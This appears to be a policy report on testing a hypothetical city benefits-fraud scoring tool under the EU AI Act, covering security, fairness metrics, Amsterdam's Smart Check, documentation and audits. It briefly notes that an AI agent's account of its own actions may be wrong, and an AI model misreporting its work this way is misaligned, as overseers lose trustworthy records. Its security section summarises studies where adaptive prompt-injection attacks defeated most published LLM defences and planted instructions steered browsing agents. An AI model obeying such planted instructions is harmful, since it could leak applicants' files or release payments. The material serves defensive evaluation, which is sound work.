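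Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes approach until something works. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences had been published with attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of attacks, and the new attacks reached 96%. The most resistant of four filters let 71% of the attacks through.

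The study shows that these defences can be broken, but it does not measure how often a typical fraudster would break them. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They warn against using these results to rank the defences, because the tests differed.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested seven web-browsing AI agents with attacks taken from real websites. When they replayed the planted instructions unchanged, 0.5% to 4% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent. When a program could revise each attack up to 64 times in response to the agent's behaviour, 31% to 95% succeeded. Some models also recognised a planted instruction when asked to look for one, yet followed the same instruction while carrying out a task. A provider therefore cannot show that its letter-reading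 model is safe by showing that the model can identify suspicious letters.

*AutoDojo* (2026) re-tested ten defences and found that several still gave protection, especially those that constrain the whole system instead of relying on the model's judgement. On one agent, five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but adaptive attacks got past all of them except Progent, which sits outside the model and limits what the agent may do with its tools. Progent's developers reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for their own attacks on it, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Developers' own figures deserve suspicion after the results of Nasr and colleagues, but *AutoDojo*'s independent test supports these.

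The 500-round study also found that a filter on the model's outputs prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, but the attackers had only black-box access, whereas attackers could see how confident the filter was in the tests where Nasr and colleagues broke filters.

### What do regulators ask for?

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The Act does not specify a test or set a maximum success rate for attackers.

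The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to release digital products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and to supply security updates. A provider that meets its essential requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, but only if the declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The provider must still meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness. As adopted, the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules begin to apply to the benefits tool. The Cyber Resilience Act generally covers software sold as a product but not software offered purely as an online service, so whether the company can use this route may depend on how it delivers its tool.

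prEN 18282, the standard meant to fill in the details of Article 15(5), is still a draft. The version sent out for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial inputs and leaks of confidential information, and on red teaming. It also covers what testers should assume about an attacker's knowledge, when to test again and how to set acceptance criteria. A provider may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable if it justifies the alternative in its technical documentation. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027. Until the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, following it gives no presumption of compliance.

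A more general standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is already available as EN 304 223. ETSI, another of the European standards bodies, adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it nationally. It is voluntary and, unlike the CEN-CENELEC draft, has no annex matching its clauses to the AI Act.

Under the ETSI standard, the developer must test every system for security before release, and the organisation that runs the system must test it again before deployment, with the developer's support. In the example, both the company and the city would test the benefits tool. The system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. If the developer finds a threat that it cannot resolve, it must tell the city. The standard recommends, but does not require, independent testers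 with relevant skills and new security tests after a major update. A company could therefore follow every mandatory clause but use only its own staff as testers and never repeat the tests.

### Can red teaming prove that a system is secure?

No finite amount of red teaming can prove that a system is secure, as critics point out, because the next attacker may try something that the testers did not. Nasr and colleagues say that a test can, at most, fail to show that a defence is broken. Designers of modern encryption can often prove that breaking it would be as hard as solving some well-studied mathematical problem, but nobody has comparable proofs for the machine learning methods in wide use. Testing therefore cannot justify a certificate stating that the benefits tool "is secure".

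A test can still measure what an attack costs. Suppose testers who know only what an applicant could know need 30 working days, at 800 euros a day, to find a reliable way of keeping false applications below the threshold. The attack then costs 24,000 euros. If each false claim brings in 6,000 euros before the city notices, four claims cover the cost and any further claims are profit. The city then knows the tool alone will not deter an organised group.

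This test can set an upper limit on the cost of an attack, but not a lower one. If the testers succeed, a similarly skilled attacker could carry out the same attack for about the same money. If they fail after 30 days, the city can't conclude that the attack costs more than 24,000 euros, because a better team might need only a week. Attack costs also fall as AI systems take over more of the work. A report of a failed attack is therefore useful only if it states who tried, with what access and for how long.

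Restricting what the system may do can support a stronger claim about its security. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that an attacker can manipulate the model. If the letter-reading model has no connection to the payment system and can open only the current applicant's records, no wording in a letter can make it release money or disclose a neighbour's file. Testers can check a short list of permissions but could never try every possible letter. The software that enforces the permissions may have faults, but testers have long experience of finding such faults with conventional security tests.

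Permissions cannot prevent evasion, because the risk score must be able to leave an application unflagged. The city can limit the damage by also investigating some unflagged applications at random. If it investigated 5% of them and investigators recognised every false one they checked, a group that submitted 50 false applications would have an 8% chance of getting them all through. With 9,200 unflagged applications a year, the city would need 460 extra investigations, nearly all of honest people. It could avoid delaying their payments by paying first and investigating afterwards, but it might not recover the money from the few who had lied.

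## How is fairness to data subjects tested before release?

"Fair" has different meanings in data protection law, equality law and statistics, so a provider can truthfully call a system fair even if it is unfair in another sense.

According to the Pulitzer Center, Smart Check counted how many addresses an applicant had on file. Suppose the benefits tool does the same. A data protection lawyer would ask whether the city may use address records in this way, whether the records are accurate and whether applicants could expect this use. An equality lawyer would ask whether some ethnic groups move house more often, so that the tool flags them more, and whether the city can justify this. A statistician would count how many people with correct forms the tool flags in each group.

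### What data protection and equality law require

Data protection law mainly requires written reasoning, in a data protection impact assessment. European data protection authorities have agreed on nine signs of high risk, and two are normally enough to make an assessment compulsory (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*). The benefits tool has at least four of these signs, because it scores people, combines data from several sources, deals with vulnerable people and can delay a service.

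In the assessment, the city describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and plans how to reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, the city must consult the data protection authority before processing begins. The EDPS suggests looking for five sources of unfairness: poor-quality training data, biased training data, a model that fits its training examples too closely, the algorithm itself, and staff who misread the output.

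The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which also covers social benefits, distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A gap in error rates is therefore not automatically unlawful, but even a modest gap can be unlawful if the city could have achieved its aim with less harm.

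The directive does not require a test before release. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but Deman (2026) argues that it is poorly suited to preventing discrimination in the legal sense. In Deman's view, the Act supports equality law by reducing bias in algorithms, but equality law still determines what counts as discrimination. A good bias test is useful evidence in a discrimination lawsuit but does not decide it.

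### Do impact assessments work?

The fundamental rights assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act will require the city to state how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool could affect and what harm each group risks. The city must also explain how staff will oversee the tool and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Unlike a data protection assessment, it also covers harm that does not come from handling data.

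Dutch public bodies have used a similar questionnaire on human rights since 2021. For the Dutch interior ministry, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) examined ten completed questionnaires, with 57 questions each. Four were thorough, and the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers. Questions about bias particularly confused respondents, many of whom wrote about data quality instead. Respondents often answered questions about the effects on citizens by describing the effects on the organisation. When asked how open they could be about the algorithm, several wrote only "very open".

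Five organisations volunteered these documents, so the average questionnaire may be worse. Blijden and colleagues checked only whether the answers fitted the questions, not whether they were true. But all the organisations said the exercise had started a discussion about ethics, which they had hardly had before.

An impact assessment can make officials think about whom a system might hurt, but it cannot measure how often the system is wrong. Amsterdam completed both kinds of assessment for Smart Check, and the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city found the bias only when it counted errors.

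### Four ways to compare groups

Suppose that 2,000 of the city's 10,000 applicants are foreign nationals and that 20% of their applications contain serious errors, compared with 10% of citizens' applications. The tool flags 480 foreign nationals and 960 citizens, and half of the flags in each group are correct.

| Measure | Definition | Foreign nationals | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants whom the tool flags | 480 of 2,000 (24%) | 960 of 8,000 (12%) |
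| False positive rate | Share of correct applications that the tool flags | 240 of 1,600 (15%) | 480 of 7,200 (6.7%) |
| False negative rate, or miss rate | Share of applications with serious errors that the tool does not flag | 160 of 400 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | 240 of 480 (50%) | 480 of 960 (50%) |

The provider can say that the tool is fair, because a flag is equally reliable for both groups and the tool misses the same share of errors in each. A foreign national with a correct form can reply that she is more than twice as likely as a citizen to wait for her money for no reason. Both statements are true. (New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software compare selection rates, which show neither.)

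One Dutch public body told Drouen and colleagues that it did not want its selection tool to be more than 50% effective, because a higher score would probably mean the tool was focused too narrowly on certain groups. In this example, precision is exactly 50% and the gap between the groups is still large, so such a cap offers no protection.

### Chouldechova's impossibility result

The provider cannot remove this conflict by choosing its figures more carefully. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who was studying software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, showed that the measures are tied together:

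FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the miss rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is precision. The base rate, p, is the share of a group's applications that actually contain serious errors.

The relation follows from counting. In a group of N applicants, pN have made serious errors, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two expressions gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N applicants without serious errors gives the false positive rate.

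With a precision of 0.5 and a miss rate of 0.4 in both groups, the results for the benefits tool are:

- foreign nationals: 0.2/0.8 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.6 = 15%
- citizens: 0.1/0.9 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.6 = 6.7%

Therefore, if base rates differ between groups but precision and miss rates are equal, the false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a tool that never flags a correct application and one that never finds an error. The derivation does not depend on the use of software, so the result applies equally to caseworkers.

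Smart Check's first version shows the same conflict in real figures. Lighthouse Reports calculated that, among applicants whose applications did not deserve investigation, the model flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch and 25.9% of the Dutch, so by this measure it was biased against non-Dutch applicants. But 39.6% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants, so by precision it was biased against the Dutch. These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data, and 47% of the Dutch ones, were labelled "investigation worthy".

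### What the result means for regulators

When base rates differ, no imperfect system can achieve equality on every measure, so a regulator has to choose which measure matters most. For the benefits tool, the strongest candidate is the false positive rate, because wrong flags do the most harm to people whose forms are correct. The provider should still report the other measures, so that everyone can see how requiring equality on one measure affects the others.

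Amsterdam chose a slightly different measure, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it rejected precision as too focused on efficiency. But its measure can hide unfairness to a group whose applications often contain errors. If 80% of a group's applications contained errors and a tool flagged everyone, it would wrongly flag only 20% of the group, even though it had flagged every applicant with a correct form. The first Smart Check wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so the city's measure was 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Their false positive rate was 1.7 times as high.

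The result does not show that any particular gap is unavoidable. If the benefits tool's precision rose from 50% to 90% with the same miss rate, the false positive rates would fall to 1.7% for foreign nationals and 0.7% for citizens. The gap would shrink from more than eight percentage points to less than one. A more accurate model can therefore narrow some gaps without widening the rest, and Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it writes that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. However, the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates would still be 2.25, so a regulator that looked only at ratios would see no improvement.

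The provider could also raise the threshold for foreign nationals until their false positive rate matched that of citizens. The tool would then miss more errors in foreign nationals' applications. It would also treat two identical applications differently because of the applicants' nationality, and a similar adjustment by ethnic origin could be direct discrimination.

The base rate may also be unreliable. It depends on which applications people judged to be wrong, and if past investigators searched foreign nationals' papers more thoroughly, they will have found more errors there. A provider that attributes a gap to different base rates should therefore have to show that investigators checked a random sample from each group equally carefully.

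### Small groups

Even a well-chosen measure gives an imprecise result for a group with few members in the test. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 5 of 50 correct applications from one group. The measured rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. The true rate may be below a 5% limit or about four times that limit. With 50 wrong flags in 500 correct applications, the interval narrows to between 8% and 13%.

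To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10%, a tester needs about 430 correct applications from each group. If a group makes up 1% of the city's applicants, collecting that many would take more than four years.

Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that correcting Smart Check for migration background could leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. Five characteristics with two values each produce 32 groups, so a test of 3,000 correct applications would contain fewer than 100 per group on average. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a tool treated 20 groups equally and a tester ran an independent check on each at the usual 5% significance level, there would be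 a 64% chance that at least one check would wrongly indicate bias.

If a rule passes a tool whenever a test finds no significant difference, the provider benefits from testing as few people as possible. If the rule instead requires proof that every group's rate is below the limit, no tool can pass for the smallest groups. A workable rule would require proof for the large groups and published intervals for the small ones, with more data to be collected in use. Regulators should say openly that this would leave small minorities with weaker protection before release.

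### Why bias tests need sensitive data

Smart Check's first version was biased by nationality even though nationality was not one of its inputs. To find such bias, testers need to know which group each person belongs to, and that information may be sensitive.

EU law generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not nationality, sex or age. Testing by nationality is a poor substitute for testing by ethnic origin, because the Dutch-born children of Moroccan immigrants count as Dutch if they hold Dutch passports.

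The original AI Act's exception for bias testing covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The company that makes the benefits tool and the city can therefore both use applicants' ethnic origin to look for bias. The city may do this but doesn't have to, and only for bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a already applies, so the company can start testing before the high-risk requirements take effect.

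Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect them, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with a record of who used the data.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
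- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

The privacy objection is that a file of benefit applicants by ethnic origin or illness is dangerous in itself. It can leak, and a later official could use it to single out the people the test was meant to protect. The Commission's proposal for the article would have relaxed the existing standard of "strictly necessary". *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU data protection authorities' response to the proposal, supported wider access in principle, since undetected bias can harm far more people than the test does. But it asked legislators to keep strict necessity and, for systems that are not high-risk, to limit the exception to serious cases. The final text restored strict necessity throughout.

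Two of the safeguards will make testing harder. The ban on access by others appears to prevent the city from sending applicants' ethnic data to the company. The company could instead send its test code to the city and receive only totals, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam. The duty to delete the data after a correction means the city would have to collect them again to find out whether the bias had come back.

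The law was only one obstacle to testing in the past. A few of the Dutch public bodies that Drouen and colleagues interviewed said that data protection rules made it difficult to use sensitive data in bias tests, but most of those interviewed had not yet made indirect discrimination an explicit part of their regular reviews. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

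### How Amsterdam tested Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its model, Smart Check, far more thoroughly, and began by measuring bias in its caseworkers' decisions. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreigners. The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged men and foreigners more often, and was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Replacing the caseworkers with this version would have shifted needless investigations from one group to another.

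To correct the bias by nationality, the city reweighted the training cases. Among those labelled "investigation worthy", it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the opposite for the other cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between a suspicious application and characteristics common among non-Western applicants.

The correction nearly closed the gap in wrong flags on the test data, but the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first version already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared even worse after the correction. The city did not notice this because it had not included parenthood in its bias analysis. It announced in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost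 all sensitive characteristics.

When the bias reversed in the pilot, it fell on the same groups that caseworkers had disadvantaged. The pilot covered only about 1,600 applications, so some of this may have been chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which matches the 22% difference in the pilot. A difference at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes equally. If both rates were twice as high, a difference of 22% or more would appear by chance only about one time in thirty.

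The city's final evaluation could not determine whether the model had a discriminatory effect, according to an account of the project on the research platform openresearch.amsterdam. The account also states that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts Lighthouse Reports' finding. Lighthouse Reports' finding is more persuasive because it is based on counts supplied by the city. But Lighthouse Reports also notes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

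Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge, ended the project because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for Deloitte. It had hoped the project would save 2.4 million euros a year.

Stopping was reasonable, because the model found no more errors than the staff did and so had no benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination. But Amsterdam then returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has several times postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that the caseworkers' process has many of the problems that critics saw in Smart Check. Requiring only software to pass a fairness test will favour the existing process,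 however unfair it is.

### The childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, families were harmed before any effective check took place. Most of the parents officials wrongly accused were migrants or the children of migrants. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the algorithm flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The algorithm also learned from experience without meaningful human oversight, which reinforced the discrimination. Families who could no longer pay their rent or mortgage faced eviction, and some couples divorced under the strain.

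The authorities could have found this pattern with simple statistics, by comparing selection rates for Dutch and non-Dutch parents before they used the algorithm and then checking a random sample from each group to see how many flags were wrong. Because the algorithm kept learning, they would have had to repeat the comparison as it changed. Amsterdam ran most of these checks and ended its pilot after about 1,600 live applications. The pilot also exposed real applicants to needless investigations, but the national system ran for six years, and the accusations drove some parents into poverty.

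## What should a developer document, and what do the documents prove?

Regulators rarely watch a provider test its system, so most of what they know about the tests comes from the provider's own records. For the benefits tool, the AI Act requires a technical file for the authorities, instructions for the city, and logs that the tool creates as it runs. These records can prove what the provider claimed and when, but how well they support those claims depends on the tests behind them.

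### The technical file

Annex IV of the Act, in the amended version marked up by Osborne Clarke, lists the minimum information the technical file must contain, as far as it applies to the system.

| What the file must contain | What a regulator can check for the benefits tool |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose, version and relation to earlier versions | Whether the city uses the version that the company tested, for the use it tested |
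| Main design choices, assumptions about the people affected, what the system optimises for, and trade-offs | Whether the company accepted more wrong flags in order to find more errors, and why |
| "Datasheets" on the training data: origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Whether the past cases resemble new applications, and who decided which ones were suspicious |
| Test data, measures and logs, with dated and signed test reports | Whether the company set its limits before it saw the results, and whether its figures add up |
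| Expected accuracy, overall and for particular groups, and foreseeable harms | Whether a good average hides a bad result for one group |
| Measures for security and human oversight | Whether the product really has them |
| Risk management, standards used, later changes and the plan for monitoring | Whether the company changed the tool after testing it |

The developer also has to explain in the file why the chosen performance measures suit the system. A company that reported accuracy of 93% and no other measure, for a tool that wrongly flags 500 people, would have to justify that choice there.

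Annex IV does not require the provider to put the training data or the model in the file. A regulator can therefore check the file for contradictions but cannot use it to rerun the tests. Amsterdam kept unusually good records of Smart Check but still could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures.

### Instructions and logs

The instructions for use must give the city the tool's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy and the foreseeable risks, including those from misuse. They must also explain how staff can oversee the tool, what maintenance it needs and how to read its logs.

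A regulator can compare the instructions with the technical file and the company's advertising, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes uses described in sales materials. If a brochure offers the tool for reopening old cases but the file covers only new applications, the company has advertised a use that it did not test.

The instructions have to include results for particular groups only "when appropriate". The authorities could therefore learn from the technical file that the tool often wrongly flags self-employed people, while the city that uses the tool is not told. A city can avoid this by requiring the developer, in the purchase contract, to provide these figures.

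The logs must help people spot risks, monitor the tool in use and notice substantial changes to it. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who checked the result. The company has to decide what to record for the benefits tool. For each application, a useful log would contain the data, the score, the model version and the investigator's decision. A regulator could then reconstruct one applicant's case, or count how often investigators overruled the tool.

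If the tool includes a language model, the log should record what the software did. Cuneo and colleagues distinguish this record from an AI agent's own account of its actions, which may be wrong.

The provider must keep the technical file for ten years but need only keep the logs under its control for six months, unless their purpose or another law requires a different period. If an applicant complains after eight months, the provider may still have a description of the logging system but no log of her case.

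### Datasheets and model cards

The "datasheets" in Annex IV have a precedent in research. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. It would list who collected the data, how, and for what uses. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document on a model's intended use, limits and performance, with separate results for different groups of people.

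Developers now publish many model cards, mostly voluntarily, but the cards often leave out what an affected person would most want to know. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation measures. About 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. The cards had 947 different section names, and information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, which makes the cards slow to compare.

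Data documentation is worse. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) cites an analysis of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which only 3.5% described the source data and 6.8% had a section on bias and limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found a similar pattern in inventories of AI model components, which usually had the basic fields filled in but largely lacked meaningful descriptions.

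Mojica-Hanke and her co-authors also searched more than 4.2 million cards on Hugging Face for references to the AI Act, and found 1,394. In 1,129 of these, the owner claimed to comply or stated who was responsible for complying, often in a sentence or two and without explaining how. Some owners passed the responsibility to whoever used the model. The study cannot show how many owners broke the law, since the high-risk rules do not apply yet, many of the models may never fall under them, and an owner can meet a requirement without naming the Act.

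Large companies have not consistently become more open. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. The method may explain part of the fall, because they changed the indicators, added companies and had to gather the information themselves for six companies. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy its training had used, but in 2025 it did not. IBM scored 95, so a developer can disclose far more than most do.

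Most of the companies published test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its test data overlapped with its training data, so readers could not rule out that a model had memorised some of the answers.

A completeness score also depends heavily on who writes the checklist. xAI came joint last in the index with 14 points, but Mamirov and his co-authors put it among the best providers, at about 80%. Their framework gives 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, such as help with weapons. About a third of the index's indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. Neither checklist suits a benefits tool. Under the framework, a provider that had never tested for bias would lose only 3 of 100 points.

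### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case sets out why the tests justify release, which even a complete file may leave the reader to work out. Engineers have long used such cases in industries like nuclear power and offshore oil, where an operator has to persuade a regulator that a plant is safe enough.

The claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. The evidence is what someone observed, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim and what else has to be true. Many cases fail because the argument doesn't hold. Epic's figures for its first sepsis model were correct under its own definition of sepsis, but hospitals needed a model that worked under theirs.

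The company could write the following short case for the benefits tool. All the figures are invented.

| | Functioning | Security | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The tool flags at least 60% of applications with serious errors and at most 5% of correct ones | An outsider cannot easily learn how to get false applications past the tool | The tool flags at most 5% of correct applications from citizens, and at most 5% from foreign nationals |
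| Test | Experts re-examine 4,000 applications without seeing the scores | Testers who know only what applicants know spend 30 working days developing a method, then try it on 200 new applications | The company breaks down the functioning results by nationality |
| Threshold | Both limits, with 95% confidence | The method gets no more than half of the false applications through, with 95% confidence | The limit for each group, with 95% confidence |
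| Population | A random sample of last year's new applications | Invented applications with a false income | 3,040 correct applications from citizens and 760 from foreign nationals |
| Version | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Result | The tool flags 136 of 200 applications with serious errors (68%) and 152 of 3,800 correct ones (4.0%) | 84 of the 200 get through (42%) | The tool wrongly flags 117 citizens (3.8%) and 35 foreign nationals (4.6%) |
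| Remaining doubt | Experts may have missed errors, and next year's applicants may differ | Better testers may find a better method, and nobody tested what a dishonest employee could do | The sample of foreign nationals is small, and nobody tested by ethnic origin |

The argument that the tool functions correctly is that a random sample represents last year's applicants, and that next year's applicants will be similar because the benefit rules have not changed. Allowing for chance, the tool finds at least about 62% of serious errors and wrongly flags at most about 4.6% of correct applications, which meets both thresholds.

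The tool misses about a third of ordinary applications with serious errors, so the security result should be compared with that rate. With the testers' method, the tool missed 42%, so the method would help a fraudster somewhat. The upper bound on the 42% figure is about 48%, just within the threshold.

### Where a sceptical reader would attack

The fairness claim fails even though both measured rates are below 5%, because with only 760 correct applications from foreign nationals, their true rate could be as high as 6%. If the measured rate stayed at 4.6%, the company would need roughly 8,000 such applications to show that the true rate was below 5%, and collecting them would take about four years. The company would do better to improve the tool or make a weaker claim. A careless or dishonest provider would write that "both groups are below the 5% limit", and a reader who did not ask about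 uncertainty would accept it.

Another gap is that the testers attacked version 2.2, while the company measured functioning and fairness on version 2.3. Unless the company can show that the changes between versions did not affect security, the case contains no evidence that version 2.3 resists attack.

The functioning claim depends on how many serious errors the experts missed. If they missed 50 that the tool also missed, the tool found 136 of 250, or 54%, and falls below its threshold. The company could estimate how many errors the experts missed by having a second group re-examine some of the applications. A reader should also ask how many versions the company tried on these 4,000 applications before it reported this one.

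Even if every claim were true, the city would not have a complete case for using the tool. At the measured rate, the tool would wrongly flag 380 of 9,500 correct applications a year, and the table does not show how many of these mistakes investigators would catch. The city council would still have to decide whether 380 needless delays a year are acceptable.

Cuneo and colleagues propose labels for how well a component meets a requirement, and the same labels would work for claims. The functioning claim might be "sufficient" within its stated scope, the fairness claim "partially sufficient", and the claim that version 2.3 is secure "not yet demonstrated". They also want a named person to be responsible for closing each gap, and a note of what evidence would close it.

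### Does documentation reward paperwork over safety?

Critics of documentation duties object that a provider can write an excellent file about a bad system. This can happen even where safety cases are well established, as in British military aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they already assumed the aircraft was safe.

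AI developers can make the same mistake, or choose what to leave out. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented. Now that language models can write model cards, a polished document is weaker evidence that anyone thought carefully about the system. Officials approved Smart Check's paperwork before the pilot showed that the model did not work.

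Defenders of documentation reply that it makes false claims punishable. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a request can be fined up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of its worldwide turnover. This deters false claims only if authorities ask for files and check them. The maximum fine for breaching the requirements themselves is higher, at 15 million euros, so a company with a bad test result may be tempted to hide it.

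Records also make faults traceable. Lighthouse Reports could link Smart Check's excess of flags to its training labels because Amsterdam had kept the code, the labels and the test results. If the city had kept only the final accuracy figure, outsiders would have known that the pilot failed but not where to look for the cause. (Courts can use such records too.)

There is little direct evidence that documentation makes systems safer. Kim and colleagues developed an assurance method that combines interviews, a rubric and a report template. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing aid, and found problems specific to each. But they ran these trials themselves, and they acknowledge that they only assume a better process leads to better outcomes. Testing that assumption would take long-term studies across many fields.

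The objection therefore justifies changing what regulators ask for, but not ending the requirement. Instead of accepting a sentence such as "we take fairness seriously", which can never be shown to be false, regulators can ask for a signed report of specific results, for example that version 2.3 wrongly flagged 35 of 760 foreign nationals. They can then check the report if they also have access to the test data.

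### Simplified documentation for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized companies may provide the information in Annex IV in a simplified way. The 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", firms that are too large to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees. The European Union justifies the extension in the amendment's recitals by saying that these firms face similar administrative burdens. A company that chooses this option must use a form drawn up by the Commission, and notified bodies must accept the form. The Commission does not appear to have published it yet, so it is unclear how much detail it will leave out.

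Testing the benefits tool probably costs more than writing the file. If experts need half an hour for each of the 4,000 applications, the functioning test alone takes 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A shorter description of the software would save the company some time at little risk to applicants. Leaving out the test reports or the results by group would save little more, since the company has to run the tests anyway, and it would remove the part of the file that a regulator most needs. A wrong flag delays an applicant's payment just as long when the provider is small.

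## Who should audit, and with what access and independence?

The provider, the city or an independent organisation could audit the benefits tool. The provider's staff can read the code, question whoever labelled the training cases and start before the tool is finished, but their employer profits only if the tool passes. The city knows its applicants and can refuse to buy, but it can inspect only what the contract allows, and it may want to approve a tool that promises savings. An independent auditor has no stake in the sale, so applicants have more reason to believe its conclusions. But it starts out knowing the least about the tool, and someone has to pay it.

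The AI Act requires only the provider's own assessment for this tool, and few companies seem likely to volunteer for more. Kim and colleagues interviewed six experts about their proposed assurance method. One, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" accepting third-party assurance, because internal teams often know the business and the system better.

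### What can an auditor learn from each kind of access?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, which could work as follows for the benefits tool.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor might find | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black box") | Submit applications and read the scores | The tool wrongly flags foreign nationals more often than citizens | The reason, and any failure that no test application triggers |
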